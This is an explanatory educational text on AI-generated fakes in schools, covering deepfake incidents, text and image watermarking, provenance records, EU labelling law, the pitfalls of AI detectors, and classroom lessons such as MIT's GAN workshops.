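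In a result that does not depend on self-rating, the share of pupils who recognised that Netflix uses AI rose from 38.5% to 65.6%, and the share for Spotify rose from 60.5% to 76.7%. The share who said the same of a microwave barely changed, from 10.2% to 11.0%, so the pupils had not just started assuming that everything uses AI. The microwave question provides the same kind of check as a measure of discernment.

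The survey did not test whether pupils could tell fakes from real recordings. The paper gives the deepfake answers only from before the workshop, so it is unclear whether more than a third of the pupils would have known what to do by the end of the day. Because the questionnaires were anonymous, Bergh and colleagues could not compare each pupil's answers before and after, and 35 pupils at one school did not hand in the second one. If those were the least interested pupils, the averages would have risen even if nobody had learned anything. Staff from the programme that ran the workshop also collected the answers, which may have encouraged pupils to answer generously.

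Sexual deepfakes do some of the worst damage. They humiliate the person shown, who may be afraid to go to school and cannot know who has seen the image or whether it will return. Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse images to an American tip line rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 440,000 in the first half of 2025, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS, though these come from far beyond schools. Making or sharing such an image of a pupil can be a crime, even when the maker is also a pupil and calls it a joke. In the United States, the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, requires social media companies to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a verified request. A pupil who is targeted has done nothing wrong and should tell a trusted adult, who can contact the platform and the police and arrange counselling. Nobody should forward or save the image,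 even as evidence. Free services such as Take It Down, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Report Remove in Britain help young people get images taken offline.

### How ready schools are

In September 2024 the research arm of Education Week, an American newspaper for educators, surveyed more than 1,100 teachers, principals and district leaders. Of these, 67% thought a deepfake had misled their pupils, but only 9% said one had misled them personally (Education Week, 2024). People who are still fooled do not know it, so the 9% is probably too low. More than half had received no training on deepfakes or rated their training as poor.

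Two years later, many educators still did not know the risks well, according to new survey data reported in Banerji's *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (2026). *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images* (Lucas, 2026) describes a British survey in which two in five head teachers had seen pupils' images misused, manipulated or used for blackmail. Fewer than half said that their school's process for asking permission to use pupils' images covered deepfakes. A parent who agreed years ago to a sports day photograph on the school website probably did not consider that a stranger could one day use it to make a deepfake.

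Illinois passed a law in 2025 that directs schools to cover deepfakes in their cyberbullying policies (Banerji, 2026, *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*). One Illinois high school has named an associate principal to act on reports, and its principal brings the pupils involved together before they return to the same classroom. Kristin Woelfel, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Banerji that policies should cover whom to tell as well as the punishment, because the first reaction a pupil gets can affect how well they recover. A victim of a sexual deepfake should be free to refuse a meeting with the other pupils involved.

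Rules written for bullying between pupils would have done little for Eiswert, though, because a colleague faked his voice and his employers had to decide what to tell parents. To prepare for a similar clip, a school also needs to settle who will examine it, who will speak for the school in the meantime, and who will correct the record if it turns out to be fake.

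## Watermarks, labels and AI detectors

The specialists who examined the Pikesville recording had to look for traces that the voice-cloning program had left by accident, but a company can also build its generator to leave a trace on purpose. The generator can hide a watermark in the words, pixels or sound for software to recognise later, and it can attach provenance data, a signed record of how somebody made and edited the file. European Union (EU) law now requires most companies that offer generators there to mark their output, and the last postponement of that duty ended on 2 December 2026. Where no mark exists, some teachers use detectors that look for an AI style, and sometimes accuse honest pupils as a result.

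### A watermark made of word choices

Text has no pixels to hide a signal in, so a text watermark has to lie in the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simple scheme in "A Watermark for Large Language Models" (2023). Before the model picks each word (or, in real systems, each piece of a word), a program uses the previous word and a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then makes the green words slightly more likely. The lists change at every word, so readers don't notice the watermark.

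Suppose a model describing a beach is equally likely to choose "quiet" or "peaceful". If only "peaceful" is green, the watermark might make the model choose it two times in three. One such choice can't show that a text is watermarked, but a long text contains many, and anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words. In text written without the watermark, about half the words will be green by chance.

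The test compares the count with that expectation:

z = (green words found − green words expected) ÷ √(number of words × green share × red share)

If the two lists are equal in size, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of that count, √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07. If the program finds 130 green words, z is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked texts would reach 130 by chance.

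The test is much less reliable on short texts. If 65 words out of 100 are green, the share is the same as before, but z is only 3, and about one unmarked text in 600 would score at least that high by chance. A school that checked 600 paragraphs of that length, all written by students without AI, could expect about one false alarm.

Predictable text is also hard to watermark. After "The capital of France is", only one next word makes sense, and a small boost to other words will not change the model's choice. A larger boost would strengthen the watermark but push the model towards worse words.

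### How SynthID differs

SynthID is Google's family of watermarks for text, images, audio and video. Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the text version in *Nature* in October 2024. This version replaces the green list with a tournament. The model draws several candidates for the next word using its usual probabilities, so a very likely word may appear more than once. The secret key and the last few words determine a random score of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round. The candidates are compared in pairs, and the one with the higher score advances, with ties settled at random. If the model draws eight candidates, for example, one word is left after three rounds.

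To check a text, the program recomputes the scores of its words and averages them. The average is about 0.5 in ordinary text and higher in watermarked text. If all eight candidates are "Paris", the tournament changes nothing, so SynthID also works poorly on text that allows little choice of words.

The advantage is in the quality of the writing. Every candidate comes from the model's own probabilities and the scores are random, so across all possible keys each word is chosen as often as it would be without the watermark. The green-list boost does not preserve the model's probabilities in this way. Dathathri and colleagues tested this on about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by at most about 0.02%, which is within the range of chance. Few people click those buttons, but a smaller test in which people compared answers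 side by side also found no significant difference.

Google's researchers also measured detection on three freely downloadable models. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, SynthID detected more marked text than the best earlier method that preserves text quality, especially when the models' word choices varied little. Longer texts were easier to recognise, and thorough rewriting or translation weakened the signal. Google was testing its own product, but it published the code, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

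A false alarm rate of 1% may suit a researcher estimating how much of the web is AI-written, but it would be far too high for accusing a pupil. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more watermarked text. It is possible to calculate roughly how strict the threshold needs to be for watermarks, but not for detectors that judge by style.

### Checking a picture

To watermark an image, one neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels and another learns to find them. By May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). People had used the check in Google's Gemini app 50 million times by then, Google reported, which is about once for every 2,000 marked images and videos.

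Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that anyone can upload an image and ask whether AI made it. Gemini looks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning". A teacher should ask which one an answer is based on. A watermark is strong evidence, but the reasoning is a chatbot's opinion, like the one a BBC journalist got about the Lancaster bridge picture.

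The mark also shows only that Google's tools generated or altered the file. A real photograph retouched with those tools may carry it, so a positive result does not mean the scene is invented.

Finding no mark proves even less. The EBU (2026) reviewed the detectors that large companies released or expanded this year and found that those from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok each recognise only material made with that company's tools. OpenAI now uses SynthID in its products, but its public checker does not yet accept video. Heavy compression or editing can weaken any of these marks. In July, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after an ordinary edit. Older images carry no mark, and people who run a freely downloadable model can choose one that adds none. According to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*,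 OpenAI's checker therefore gives no definite verdict when it finds no mark.

### Provenance data and how it gets lost

The main standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Its records are called Content Credentials. When a camera or program saves a picture, it records facts such as the device, the time and whether AI was involved. It also computes a short code from the picture. This code would change if even one pixel did. The maker of the device or program then digitally signs the record.

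Software that opens the file can check that the signature is genuine and that the code still matches the image. If someone alters the image without adding a new signed entry, the check fails. A valid record can hold far more information than a watermark, including a list of edits.

The record is also easier to lose, because it is stored alongside the picture rather than in it. A screenshot does not copy it. Converting the picture to another format can remove it, and many apps strip such data from uploaded files to save space or protect privacy. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users anything about where the video came from, and it did so in the description. A pupil who received the fake shark picture in a group chat would probably find no record to check.

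The record also covers a file's history but doesn't confirm that its caption is true. A genuine photograph of a 2019 flood keeps its valid signature when somebody posts it as a picture of last night's storm, although a pupil who opened the record could read the date. Google's Pixel phones now sign photographs as they take them, which helps honest photographers more than it hinders dishonest ones. If the photograph of the Detroit crowd that Donald Trump called an AI fake had been signed, his claim would have been easier to refute.

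### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets out the duties to mark and label. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* distinguishes providers, which supply AI systems, from deployers, which use them for professional purposes. As of December 2026 all of the following duties apply:

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
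| Let people know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output so that software can recognise it (systems new to the market) | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| The same, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Providers | 2 December 2026 |
| Label deepfakes so that people can see or hear that they are AI-made | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
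| Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

Of the marking and labelling duties, only the marking of output from older systems was postponed, by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This amending law also postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reported that a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on the day the grace period ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaking the marking and labelling rules, and €35 million or 7% for breaking the ban.

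The Act defines deepfakes more broadly than most people do, to include realistic AI images, audio and video of objects, places and events as well as people. The Commission also counts depictions of things that could plausibly exist, so the video of rabbits on a trampoline would probably qualify. Obvious satire and art need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work.

The deployers' duties do not cover private use. A pupil who posts an AI video of rabbits for fun does not have to label it, but an account that regularly earns money from such videos does. Pablo Xavier made his pictures of the Pope as a hobby, so he would not have had to label them even if he had lived in the EU. The pictures would still have carried the generator's hidden mark, because the provider must add it whoever the user is. A class could apply the same rules to the café owner with the fifty invented reviews. The café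 is a business, but its reviews are text and hardly a matter of public debate, so Article 50 probably does not require a label. Laws against fake reviews would apply instead.

### What the code of practice asks for

The Act does not prescribe a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026, gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one of its two sections. Signatories of the section on marking include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral (European Commission, 2026).

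Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists what that section requires. Images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs need both a signed record and an invisible watermark, so that one may survive if the other is lost. The IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, thinks that only C2PA currently meets the description of the signed record. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, has no file to hold a record, so it needs only a watermark. Text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, needs no watermark, which would exempt most of the café owner's reviews.

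Signatories must also offer free detectors. Fact-checkers currently have to try each company's detector in turn. The code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for a way to find the right one directly. Companies may limit their plain-text detectors to verified experts, such as authorities, researchers, journalists and fact-checkers, because detection is less reliable for plain text. Orrick's list of these experts does not include teachers, so teachers may not be able to use text watermarks to check homework for some time.

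Deployers that sign the other section promise to use the EU's "AI" icon or an equivalent label. A video must show the label at the start, and an audio deepfake must open with a spoken notice.

The text rule has been the most controversial. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its future Claude models would watermark their text, critics replied that steering a model's word choices must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, answered that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the 200-token limit exists for this reason (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The published SynthID results support her answer for the models Google tested.

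In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) objects that a flood of overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse the people they are meant to help, though Google has an interest in lighter rules. A harder problem is that labels depend on honest deployers. Dazhon Darien, for example, would not have begun his recording with a spoken notice even if the law had required one.

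### Detectors that look for AI style

Some detectors need no watermark and judge whether a text resembles AI writing in general. Early ones measured how predictable each word was to a language model, on the theory that people make more surprising choices. Newer ones are classifiers that developers train on many human and AI texts, often paired by subject, until the program can tell the two apart. These detectors produce a score, which does not show where the text came from.

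Early AI detectors performed poorly. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023. In the company's tests, it had caught only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. That year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese test-takers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. People writing in a second language tend to use more common words, and the detectors were more likely to flag predictable wording.

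Later tests have mostly not found this bias against non-native speakers in better tools. Yang Jiang and colleagues at the testing organisation ETS trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and in 2024 reported high accuracy and no such bias. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported in 2023 that it wrongly flagged 1.4% of longer texts by learners of English and 1.3% of those by native speakers. However, Turnitin was testing its own product, and ETS tested its detectors on the same kind of essay it had trained them on. The 2023 finding of bias no longer fairly describes every detector, but a school cannot assume that its own detector is unbiased.

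In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared four detectors on six kinds of text at several lengths. The three commercial tools did much better than the free one. Only Pangram, a commercial tool, could keep wrong flags to at most 0.5% of human texts without missing much AI text. School essays can be harder to classify than the test texts, because a pupil may write part of an essay and a chatbot the rest. Detectors also need retraining as models change, so a good score in 2025 does not guarantee one on text from a model released in late 2026.

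Detectors for images and sound have done worse outside the laboratory. Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected deepfakes that circulated online in 2024 and ran freely available detectors on them. The detectors' scores on a standard measure of accuracy were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. This summer Nvidia released a detector that looks for statistical traces in AI video from any company's model. The EBU got mixed results from a trial version.

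### When a detector accuses a pupil

Even an accurate detector can be wrong in a large share of the cases it flags. Suppose pupils hand in 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100, and a detector catches 90% of the AI essays but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 90 AI essays and 45 that pupils wrote themselves, so one in three of its flags is wrong.

The share of flags that are false depends heavily on how many pupils cheat. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would correctly flag 18 of them and wrongly flag 49 honest essays, so nearly three in four flags would be false. In the original example, if the detector wrongly flagged only 0.5% of honest essays, it would flag just four or five of them, alongside the 90 written by AI.

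If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest work, a pupil who hands in 40 honest pieces over a year has about an 18% chance of being flagged at least once. That assumes the errors fall at random. If they fall mostly on pupils with a plain or formal style, a few pupils will be accused repeatedly, and a teacher might mistake the repeated flags for proof of cheating.

In December 2025 NPR reported on a 17-year-old in Maryland who lost marks on a piece about the music she listened to because a detector estimated the probability of AI use at about 31%. Taken at face value, that figure means she probably wrote it herself. She began running her homework through detectors before handing it in, which made each assignment take longer. An honest pupil who does this may also rewrite good sentences until the software stops flagging them.

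At the Australian Catholic University, staff reported nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation found that the university dismissed about a quarter of all its cases, and that some students had waited months with their results withheld. A dismissed case isn't always a false accusation, since the university may have had too little proof. The university stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

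Some groups of students may be wrongly accused more often than others. In a 2024 Common Sense Media survey, 20% of Black American teenagers said that a teacher had wrongly flagged their work as AI-made, compared with 7% of white and 10% of Latino teenagers. These are self-reports and do not show whether software or a teacher's suspicion led to the accusations.

When a detector flags a pupil's essay, the pupil cannot easily prove that they did not use a chatbot. In a copying case, the teacher can produce the original and the pupil can dispute the likeness, but a detector's score comes with no original to compare. Drafts, the document's editing history and a conversation about the essay give both sides something to discuss.

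Teachers can also use the penalty formula that Kalai and colleagues proposed for chatbots. A teacher who thinks accusing an innocent pupil is nine times as bad as missing a cheat should accuse only when at least 90% sure. In the example of 1,000 essays, a flag alone makes the teacher only 67% sure, which is below that threshold. Pupils could choose their own ratio, work out the threshold and say whether they would keep the same ratio if they were the accused.

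### What labels do to readers

A label such as "AI-generated" describes how a picture or text was made, not whether it is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how readers respond to the label in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2024. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they carried the label, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a chatbot had written them. The label "false" lowered ratings three times as much. Many participants assumed that AI had written the whole item without supervision.

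A label that lowers belief in true and false items equally does not improve readers' discernment. It lowers belief in an accurate weather report that AI helped to write by as much as it does in an invented one. Publishers therefore have a reason to avoid the label, and Uuk cites evidence from Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge that engagement drops when people know that media are AI-made.

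In "Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images" (2025), Sandra Höltervennhoff, Jonas Ricker and colleagues showed claims with images to more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labels on AI images made both false and true claims less credible. When some images carried labels, false claims with real, unlabelled photographs became more believable, seemingly because participants took the missing label as a sign that the claim was sound. Labelling AI images can therefore make real photographs with false captions, one of the oldest kinds of misinformation, more convincing.

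Psychologists had already found a similar effect with fact-checking labels. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) showed people false headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, people would share about 30% of them. When some carried a warning, people would share 16% of those and 36% of the false headlines without one.

Labels may have less effect on arguments than on headlines. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although almost everyone who saw one believed it. Readers have little to judge a headline by except its source, but a message that gives reasons can persuade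 them regardless of who wrote it. Labels would therefore probably do little to make the chatbots in the *Science* experiments less persuasive.

Pennycook and colleagues also found that marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect they had measured. False headlines without warnings no longer gained credibility, because readers could see that nobody had checked the unmarked ones. Signed photographs could do the same for pictures if platforms kept and displayed the signatures. However, real photographs taken by honest people whose cameras do not sign them would begin to look doubtful.

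## The MIT workshops on generative models

Labels and detectors miss many fakes, so pupils also have to rely on their own judgement, which may improve if they learn how generators work. A team at the MIT Media Lab tried teaching this to 72 children in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Ali, DiPaola and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Generative Models with Middle School Students*, describe the four online workshops and report finding no earlier school curriculum on the subject.

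All but two of the pupils were in grades 5 to 9 (roughly ages 10 to 15), and half were girls. They met on Zoom for two or three hours a day over one to three weeks. The lessons required no programming or advanced mathematics, and everything ran in a web browser so that children with old laptops could take part. The course focused on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which at the time produced the most convincing fake faces.

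### The lessons in order

The course opened with a game called "Created by GANs or Not". Pupils looked at or listened to works such as a filtered photograph, a knock-knock joke and a version of "Happy Birthday", and marked each one as made by AI, not made by AI, or unsure. The teachers then revealed that AI had made all of them. This surprised the pupils, as the team intended, because they had tended to think that AI made the arty pieces but not the photographic ones. But the game is poor practice at telling AI work from human work, because a pupil who answered "AI" every time would have got full marks.

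The workshops then explained GANs, and *What are GANs?* (Ali, DiPaola and Breazeal, 2021) sets out the explanation in more detail. In it, an art teacher who has seen many Picassos asks a pupil who has never seen one to paint a Picasso. The pupil hands in a random painting, and the teacher rejects it with a hint such as "fewer circles". After enough attempts, the teacher can no longer tell the pupil's work from a real Picasso. The pupil stands for the generator, the network that makes fakes, and the teacher for the discriminator, the network that tries to catch them.

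Pupils then acted this out in a web game. One group played the generator and had to fill seven to nine squares of an empty six-by-six grid. The other group played the discriminator and had a set of simple faces, drawn on the same kind of grid, that the generators could not see. If a pattern the generators submitted did not resemble these faces, the discriminators coloured one or two of its squares green, for right, and the same number red, for wrong. The generators used these hints in their next attempt.

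One pupil guessed a heart, another noticed that the answer seemed symmetrical, and a third suggested that two dots at the top were eyes. Games averaged about 15 minutes and 5.25 rounds. The generators got a face past the discriminators in three of the four games, and the teachers stopped the fourth early. None of the winning faces exactly matched a face in the set, so the pupils had made something new that resembled the examples.

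The pupils spent about ten minutes on each of up to four AI tools. "This Person Does Not Exist" shows photographs of invented people, and "AI News Anchor" shows a synthetic newsreader. Sketch RNN finishes a drawing that the user starts, and AI Duet plays a piano response to a tune. For each tool they tried, pupils wrote down what it generated, what data it had learned from, and how it could do the most good and the most harm.

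The pupils then had a lesson on deepfakes, with a quiz before and after it. Finally, they made illustrated stories with a text generator and a program that redrew their doodles in a chosen style. One girl drew a snake, gave it the texture of a lollipop, and had the text generator continue "It's sunny out today" in the style of the novel *Life of Pi*. Most pupils noticed that the generated text was random or made no sense.

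### How a GAN learns

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives either that picture or a real one from the training examples, and estimates the probability that it is real, from 0 to 1. Both networks train on the same score, averaged over many pictures:

score = ln(estimate for a real picture) + ln(1 − estimate for a fake)

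Here ln is the natural logarithm. The score reaches its maximum of 0 when the discriminator gives every real picture 1 and every fake 0. The training program adjusts the discriminator to raise the score and the generator to lower it.

Suppose the discriminator gives a real face 0.9 and a fake face 0.2. The score is −0.105 − 0.223, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its fakes get 0.6, the score falls to −0.105 − 0.916, or about −1.02. The program then adjusts the discriminator to detect the remaining differences between the fakes and the photographs, and the score rises again.

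Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out the best possible estimate for any given picture:

estimate = frequency among real pictures ÷ (frequency among real pictures + frequency among fakes)

Suppose mismatched earrings are three times as common in the fakes as in the photographs. Based on the earrings alone, the estimated probability that a face wearing them is real is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.25. Once the generator draws them exactly as often as they occur in photographs, the estimate is 0.5 and the earrings are no longer a clue. If the same became true of every feature, the discriminator could only guess.

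GANs make it harder to teach pupils to spot fake pictures by their flaws. A GAN trains its generator to remove the flaws that its discriminator finds, so the flaws that remain are those the discriminator missed or the generator could not fix. The discriminator only compares pictures with other pictures, but pupils can also ask whether the event would have made the news or who posted the picture first.

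The grid game simplifies this process. A real discriminator gives a probability instead of red and green squares, and the program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect that probability. A real discriminator also has to learn what a face looks like, which the pupils already knew. That knowledge also helped the pupils acting as generators. There are about 133 million ways to fill seven, eight or nine squares of a 36-square grid, but they needed only about five attempts because they could guess what the pattern was meant to be. A real generator starts without this knowledge and needs a very large number of attempts.

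One pupil on the generator side was "totally confused" because the discriminators never gave the right answer. This is one of the more realistic parts of the game, since a real generator never receives the right answer either. Ali and colleagues suggest playing twice so that everyone takes both roles.

Diffusion models overtook GANs partly because the two networks in a GAN are hard to keep in balance. If one gets too far ahead, the other may stop learning. A generator can also settle on a few pictures that fool the other network and make little else, like a team in the grid game sending in the same smiley face every round. Diffusion training avoids both problems by giving the network a fixed target, the noise that the program added. The MIT lessons therefore explain a design that no longer produces most of the fakes pupils see.

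### What the pupils learned

Some pupils reported on several tools, and the team received 99 responses in all:

| Tool | Responses | Knew what it generates | Knew what data it learned from | Harm named most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This Person Does Not Exist | 23 | 100% | 78% | Deception (15) |
| AI News Anchor | 9 | 100% | 56% | Loss of jobs (4) |
| Sketch RNN | 39 | 87% | 64% | Inappropriate drawings (10) |
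| AI Duet | 28 | 79% | 43% | Copyright (5) |

Pupils understood what the tools made better than the data the tools had learned from. Many confused the training data with their own drawing or tune. Ali and colleagues attributed this to the lessons, which said too little about datasets, and to the tools that looked least like the grid game. Another likely reason is that the form asked what data the discriminator was using, which was misleading for Sketch RNN and AI Duet. These tools use recurrent neural networks, which predict the next stroke or note and have no discriminator.

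The team also gave 43 pupils a short test on GANs before and after the workshop. One question asked what happens when a discriminator rejects a generated picture of clouds (the generator makes another). Another asked pupils to mark statements true or false, but the three statements printed in the paper are all true, so a pupil who ticked "true" every time would have got them right. The feedback forms are better evidence, because pupils had to write down one thing they had learned. Of the 44 who replied, 27 said they had learned how GANs work, and 15 of those mentioned the generator and discriminator without prompting.

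Pupils could also name harms. For "This Person Does Not Exist", 15 of the 23 responses, or 65%, named deception (the figure in the paper's text is 88%, which does not match its table). One pupil pointed out that somebody could use such a face to blame another person for an incident. But the form had a direct question about the worst harm, which nobody had asked the pupils before the course. Some could probably have given the same answer on the first day.

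Hardly anybody mentioned deception in connection with the tools that produce drawings or music. It makes sense to worry most about realistic fakes of people, but text can mislead too. A chatbot can describe hot springs that don't exist, and a café can post fake reviews. A course built around pictures may leave pupils less alert to false text.

The deepfake quiz produced the weakest result. Pupils judged whether videos were deepfakes and gave reasons, then learned strategies for spotting them and took the same quiz again. The 45 pupils' average score rose from 51.25 to 54.89 (*p* = 0.12). If the lesson had no effect, chance would produce a gain at least that large about 12 times in 100. Most studies use a test that also counts drops of that size, which would raise the figure to about 24 in 100.

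The gain is about 0.24 SD, so it would be small even if it were real. With so few pupils, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 10. There was also no control group of similar pupils who took the quiz twice without the lesson, so familiarity with the videos might account for any improvement. The lack of a control group also weakens the other before-and-after results. Pupils said the clues were tiny and the fakes very convincing. Ali and colleagues were not surprised by the result, since even experts can be fooled.

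The MIT STEP Lab, which develops educational technology, later adapted the lessons for ordinary classrooms. Its deepfake lesson (MIT STEP Lab, 2022) covers seven clues: hair, eyes, side profile, emotions, teeth, background and asymmetry. The lesson now carries a note that teachers should treat the material as "foundational, but not current". The Media Lab has also updated its material, and pupils in one of its later workshops generate images with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model.

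### Teaching ethics inside the technical lessons

In the MIT workshops, pupils discussed the benefits and harms of the tools while trying them out, rather than in a lesson at the end. Williams, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *AI + Ethics Curricula for Middle School Youth*, call this "embedded ethics". They cite research by Michael Skirpan and colleagues, which found that computer science students thought more broadly about the consequences of what they built when ethics ran through the whole course than when it came at the end or in a separate course. They also argue that because many of these ethical questions are still open, pupils learn that their own opinions matter.

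The approach works best when a technical fact changes the answer to an ethical question. MIT STEP Lab's *2.3 AI Generated Art Lesson* (2022) asks who owns a picture that a GAN made. The candidates include the programmer, the person who chose the training pictures, the person who drew the first doodle, and the generator itself. Pupils have to propose and defend a rule, which they can't do well without knowing what each candidate contributed.

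However, *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) acknowledges that embedded ethics has spread faster than the evidence for it. The study reports positive results, but from students in computer science courses at Northeastern University. *Integrating Ethics and Career Futures with Technical Learning to Promote AI Literacy*, a study of younger pupils by Zhang, Lee and colleagues, describes itself as exploratory. The MIT workshops can't show whether integration helps, because all 72 pupils had the integrated version.

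In practice, a mixed lesson also leaves less time for each half, and a computing teacher may never have led a discussion about right and wrong. Williams and colleagues trained teachers before their workshops and met them again at the end of each day, which few schools could do. The ethics half can also become superficial. The form used in the MIT workshops covered ethics only by asking how each tool could do the most good and the most harm. Describing a harm such as deception is a start, but it does not require a pupil to decide when deception is wrong, who is to blame or whether a label would help. After the workshops, Ali and colleagues revised the course so that pupils would also consider how others might use the stories and pictures they had made themselves.

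Pupils don't need to know anything about voice cloning to debate whether a teacher should have forwarded the Pikesville recording to a pupil. But they do need to know how language models work before they can fairly judge whether a company could have prevented a hallucination. A school could cover ethical questions that need technical knowledge in computing lessons and leave the rest to English, history or any other lesson with time for a proper argument.

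### Lessons in use in 2025 and 2026

Of the several free lessons that now cover similar ground, the closest to the MIT workshops is Day of AI's *How Do Machines Create?*, a two-hour unit for middle schools. Day of AI is a curriculum that began at MIT, and its Australian branch ran the workshop that Bergh and colleagues evaluated. In three lessons, pupils distinguish AI that classifies from AI that creates, do drawing activities modelled on GANs and diffusion models, and propose rules for using deepfakes responsibly. The unit is more technically up to date than the MIT workshops, but it leaves the ethics of deepfakes to the last lesson, whereas the MIT pupils discussed benefits and harms as they tried each tool.

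Edutopia's *Real, Fake, or Deepfake?* (2025) describes a 60-minute lesson, most of it spent on evidence. The class first watches a six-second clip of a cat diving into a swimming pool and separates what it observed from what it inferred. Pupils then watch four more clips, three of them misleading, and walk to the corner of the room for the one they think is real. In every class, nobody chose the celebrity advertisement and the pupils split evenly among the other three clips, so only about a third were right, the same as if they had guessed among those three.

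The teachers had made screen recordings of the clips so that titles and comments wouldn't reveal the answers. That makes the puzzle harder, but it also removes the information a careful viewer would check first, such as who posted the clip and when.

The last part of the lesson restores that information. Pupils compare two websites, one of which was designed to teach about misinformation and describes an invented animal, the Pacific Northwest tree octopus. They look up the university that site mentions, check its Latin and run reverse image searches. A third of them carried on at home, and the next day the class came back with evidence. Nobody measured what they had learned, but their work differed strikingly from the guessing at the four corners. However, the octopus is easier to expose than a good deepfake, because anyone who knows that octopuses live in the sea already has a reason to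 doubt it.

Share My Lesson's *Truth, Tricks, and AI*, also by Day of AI, is a 50- to 60-minute lesson for grades 6 to 12. It is the only one of these lessons that covers chatbots' mistakes in much depth as well as fake pictures. Pupils practise lateral reading and the "Rule of Three", usually taught as finding three sources that agree. Agreement means little if all three copied the same source, so pupils should also check where each got its information. Day of AI warns on its own page for the lesson that it may take two or more class periods.

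The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, runs a video series in which viewers see three short clips and have to find the one AI made. In *Two Truths and AI* (Minichiello, 2026), host Dan Evon explains that most of the clips come from his own social media feeds. When a suspicious clip turns out to be AI-made, he looks for two real ones on the same theme. The newsletter also offers a new classroom activity with a printed worksheet.

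This quiz is better practice than the all-AI game at MIT because it has more real clips than fake ones, so viewers have to accept two surprising clips as true. But they know that exactly one is fake, which nobody scrolling through a feed knows. The clips are hard even for professionals. News Literacy Project's *Stumping a savvy audience with 2 Truths and AI* (2026) reports that the quiz stumped many in a room of journalists, civic leaders and academics when Evon tried it on them in February 2026.

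| Lesson | Time | What pupils mainly do | Skill it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Do Machines Create? | 2 hours | Act out how generators work, then write rules for deepfakes | Understanding the technology and its ethics |
| Real, Fake, or Deepfake? | 60 minutes | Judge clips, then investigate two websites | Giving evidence and checking sources |
| Truth, Tricks, and AI | 50–60 minutes or more | Check viral claims and chatbot answers | Lateral reading |
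| Two Truths and AI | A few minutes per video | Find one fake among three clips | Looking closely |

None of these descriptions includes a controlled trial, so teachers can choose among the activities only by how well each one fits their aim.

### A worked lesson

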